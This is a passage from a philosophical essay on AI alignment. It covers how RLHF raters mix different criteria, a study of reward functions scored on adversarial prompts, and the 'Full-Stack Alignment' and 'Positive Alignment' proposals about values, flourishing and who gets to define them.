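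Chatbot users come closer to rating answers for themselves, but it is still unclear what their ratings measure. A student might prefer the answer without the Pell Grant because she finds it more pleasant to read, because she wants it for her own application, or because she thinks it is the best answer for students in general. A hedonist could use the first kind of rating as evidence of well-being, and a desire theorist could use the second. The third is a moral judgement, and adding it to the others would repeat the mistake in the Desdemona example, where she lost her share of the cake.

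Asking everyone for the third kind of judgement would at least make their ratings comparable. If the two users who favour A by 1.5 knew that B was worth 5 to someone else and judged by the total, they would pick B. But well-off students may not know how much the grant matters to others, and raters who do know could still disagree about whether to judge by the total.

Siththaranjan and colleagues provide some evidence that mixing criteria has practical effects. They used a data set in which raters picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless answer in the other half. They checked how often a reward function preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts that people had written to trick chatbots. The rate was 52.4% after training on the helpfulness ratings alone, 3.7% on the harmlessness ratings alone, and 25.1% on both. It's not enough to discard the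 helpfulness ratings, because a reward function trained only on the harmlessness ratings was useless for judging ordinary answers.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimated a range of scores for each answer and judged the answer by its low end. Their best version reduced the rate to 13.4%, with little effect on judgements of helpfulness. The method is cautious about answers that people disagree on, which suits harmful requests. It could work less well in the Pell Grant case, where people disagree because a minority needs the answer.

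### Values and flourishing instead of preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object to relying on preferences even for a single user. A choice can come from a lasting value, an addiction or social pressure, and a preference ranking doesn't record which. If a social media company treats scrolling as a preference, it will offer more scrolling to someone who wants closer friendships. Economists have tried to filter out distorted choices, but Edelman and colleagues argue that every filter depends on a standard from outside the preferences. The hall's managers found the same with desires adapted to deprivation.

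Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which would record what people care about and why, in a structure that separates values from passing tastes. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Edelman and colleagues admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. In the research they draw on, flourishing includes health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. This resembles an objective list theory of well-being, but they want users and communities to decide what a system should promote.

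The two proposals suggest different ways of handling conflict between people. Edelman and colleagues treat a dispute about values as partly an exchange of reasons. One side may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while the other may want limits because harmful speech threatens people's dignity. A preference ranking would record only that they disagree, but a record of their reasons might reveal a policy that both could accept. This is an advantage when the dispute rests on a misunderstanding or a poor set of options. But Ana and Ben could understand each other's reasons perfectly and still need the hall on the same evening. The managers would then need a scale and an aggregation rule to decide how much weight to give sleep against singing.

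Laukkonen and colleagues rely more on letting people and communities make different choices, with many centres of oversight instead of one. That works well for personal assistants, which can give Ana and Ben different advice. It works less well if Ben's assistant helps him flourish by booking the hall every night, because others then can't use it. Local control also leaves open which community should decide when a choice affects several.

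Another objection to designing for flourishing is that developers would decide what counts as flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, raise this danger themselves. They distinguish guidance that a user has agreed to from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines the user's goals. Consent removes much of the objection when users understand the options and can easily refuse. But the developer still writes the options and sets the default, so a user who never changes the settings gets the developer's definition of flourishing.

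Under a thick model, whether Ben's singing is a value or merely a taste could determine whether it gets any weight against Ana's sleep. Edelman and colleagues could reply that thick models constrain only what can count as a value, much as grammar constrains sentences without determining what anyone says. That comparison seems too generous, because no rule of grammar determines whether a person's interests get any weight.

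Developers would still make these decisions if they went back to preferences, because they choose the raters and tell them what to judge. As Wojtowicz and colleagues point out, RLHF already weights people by who gets to label the data. A published list is at least easier to criticise than weights that nobody wrote down, but a developer who is confident about what is good for people may discount people's objections. Someone who dislikes an assistant's idea of flourishing can switch to another, but a patient waiting for a kidney can't choose a different allocation system. The operator's consent isn't enough there, and patients have a much stronger claim to a say in what the system counts as a benefit.
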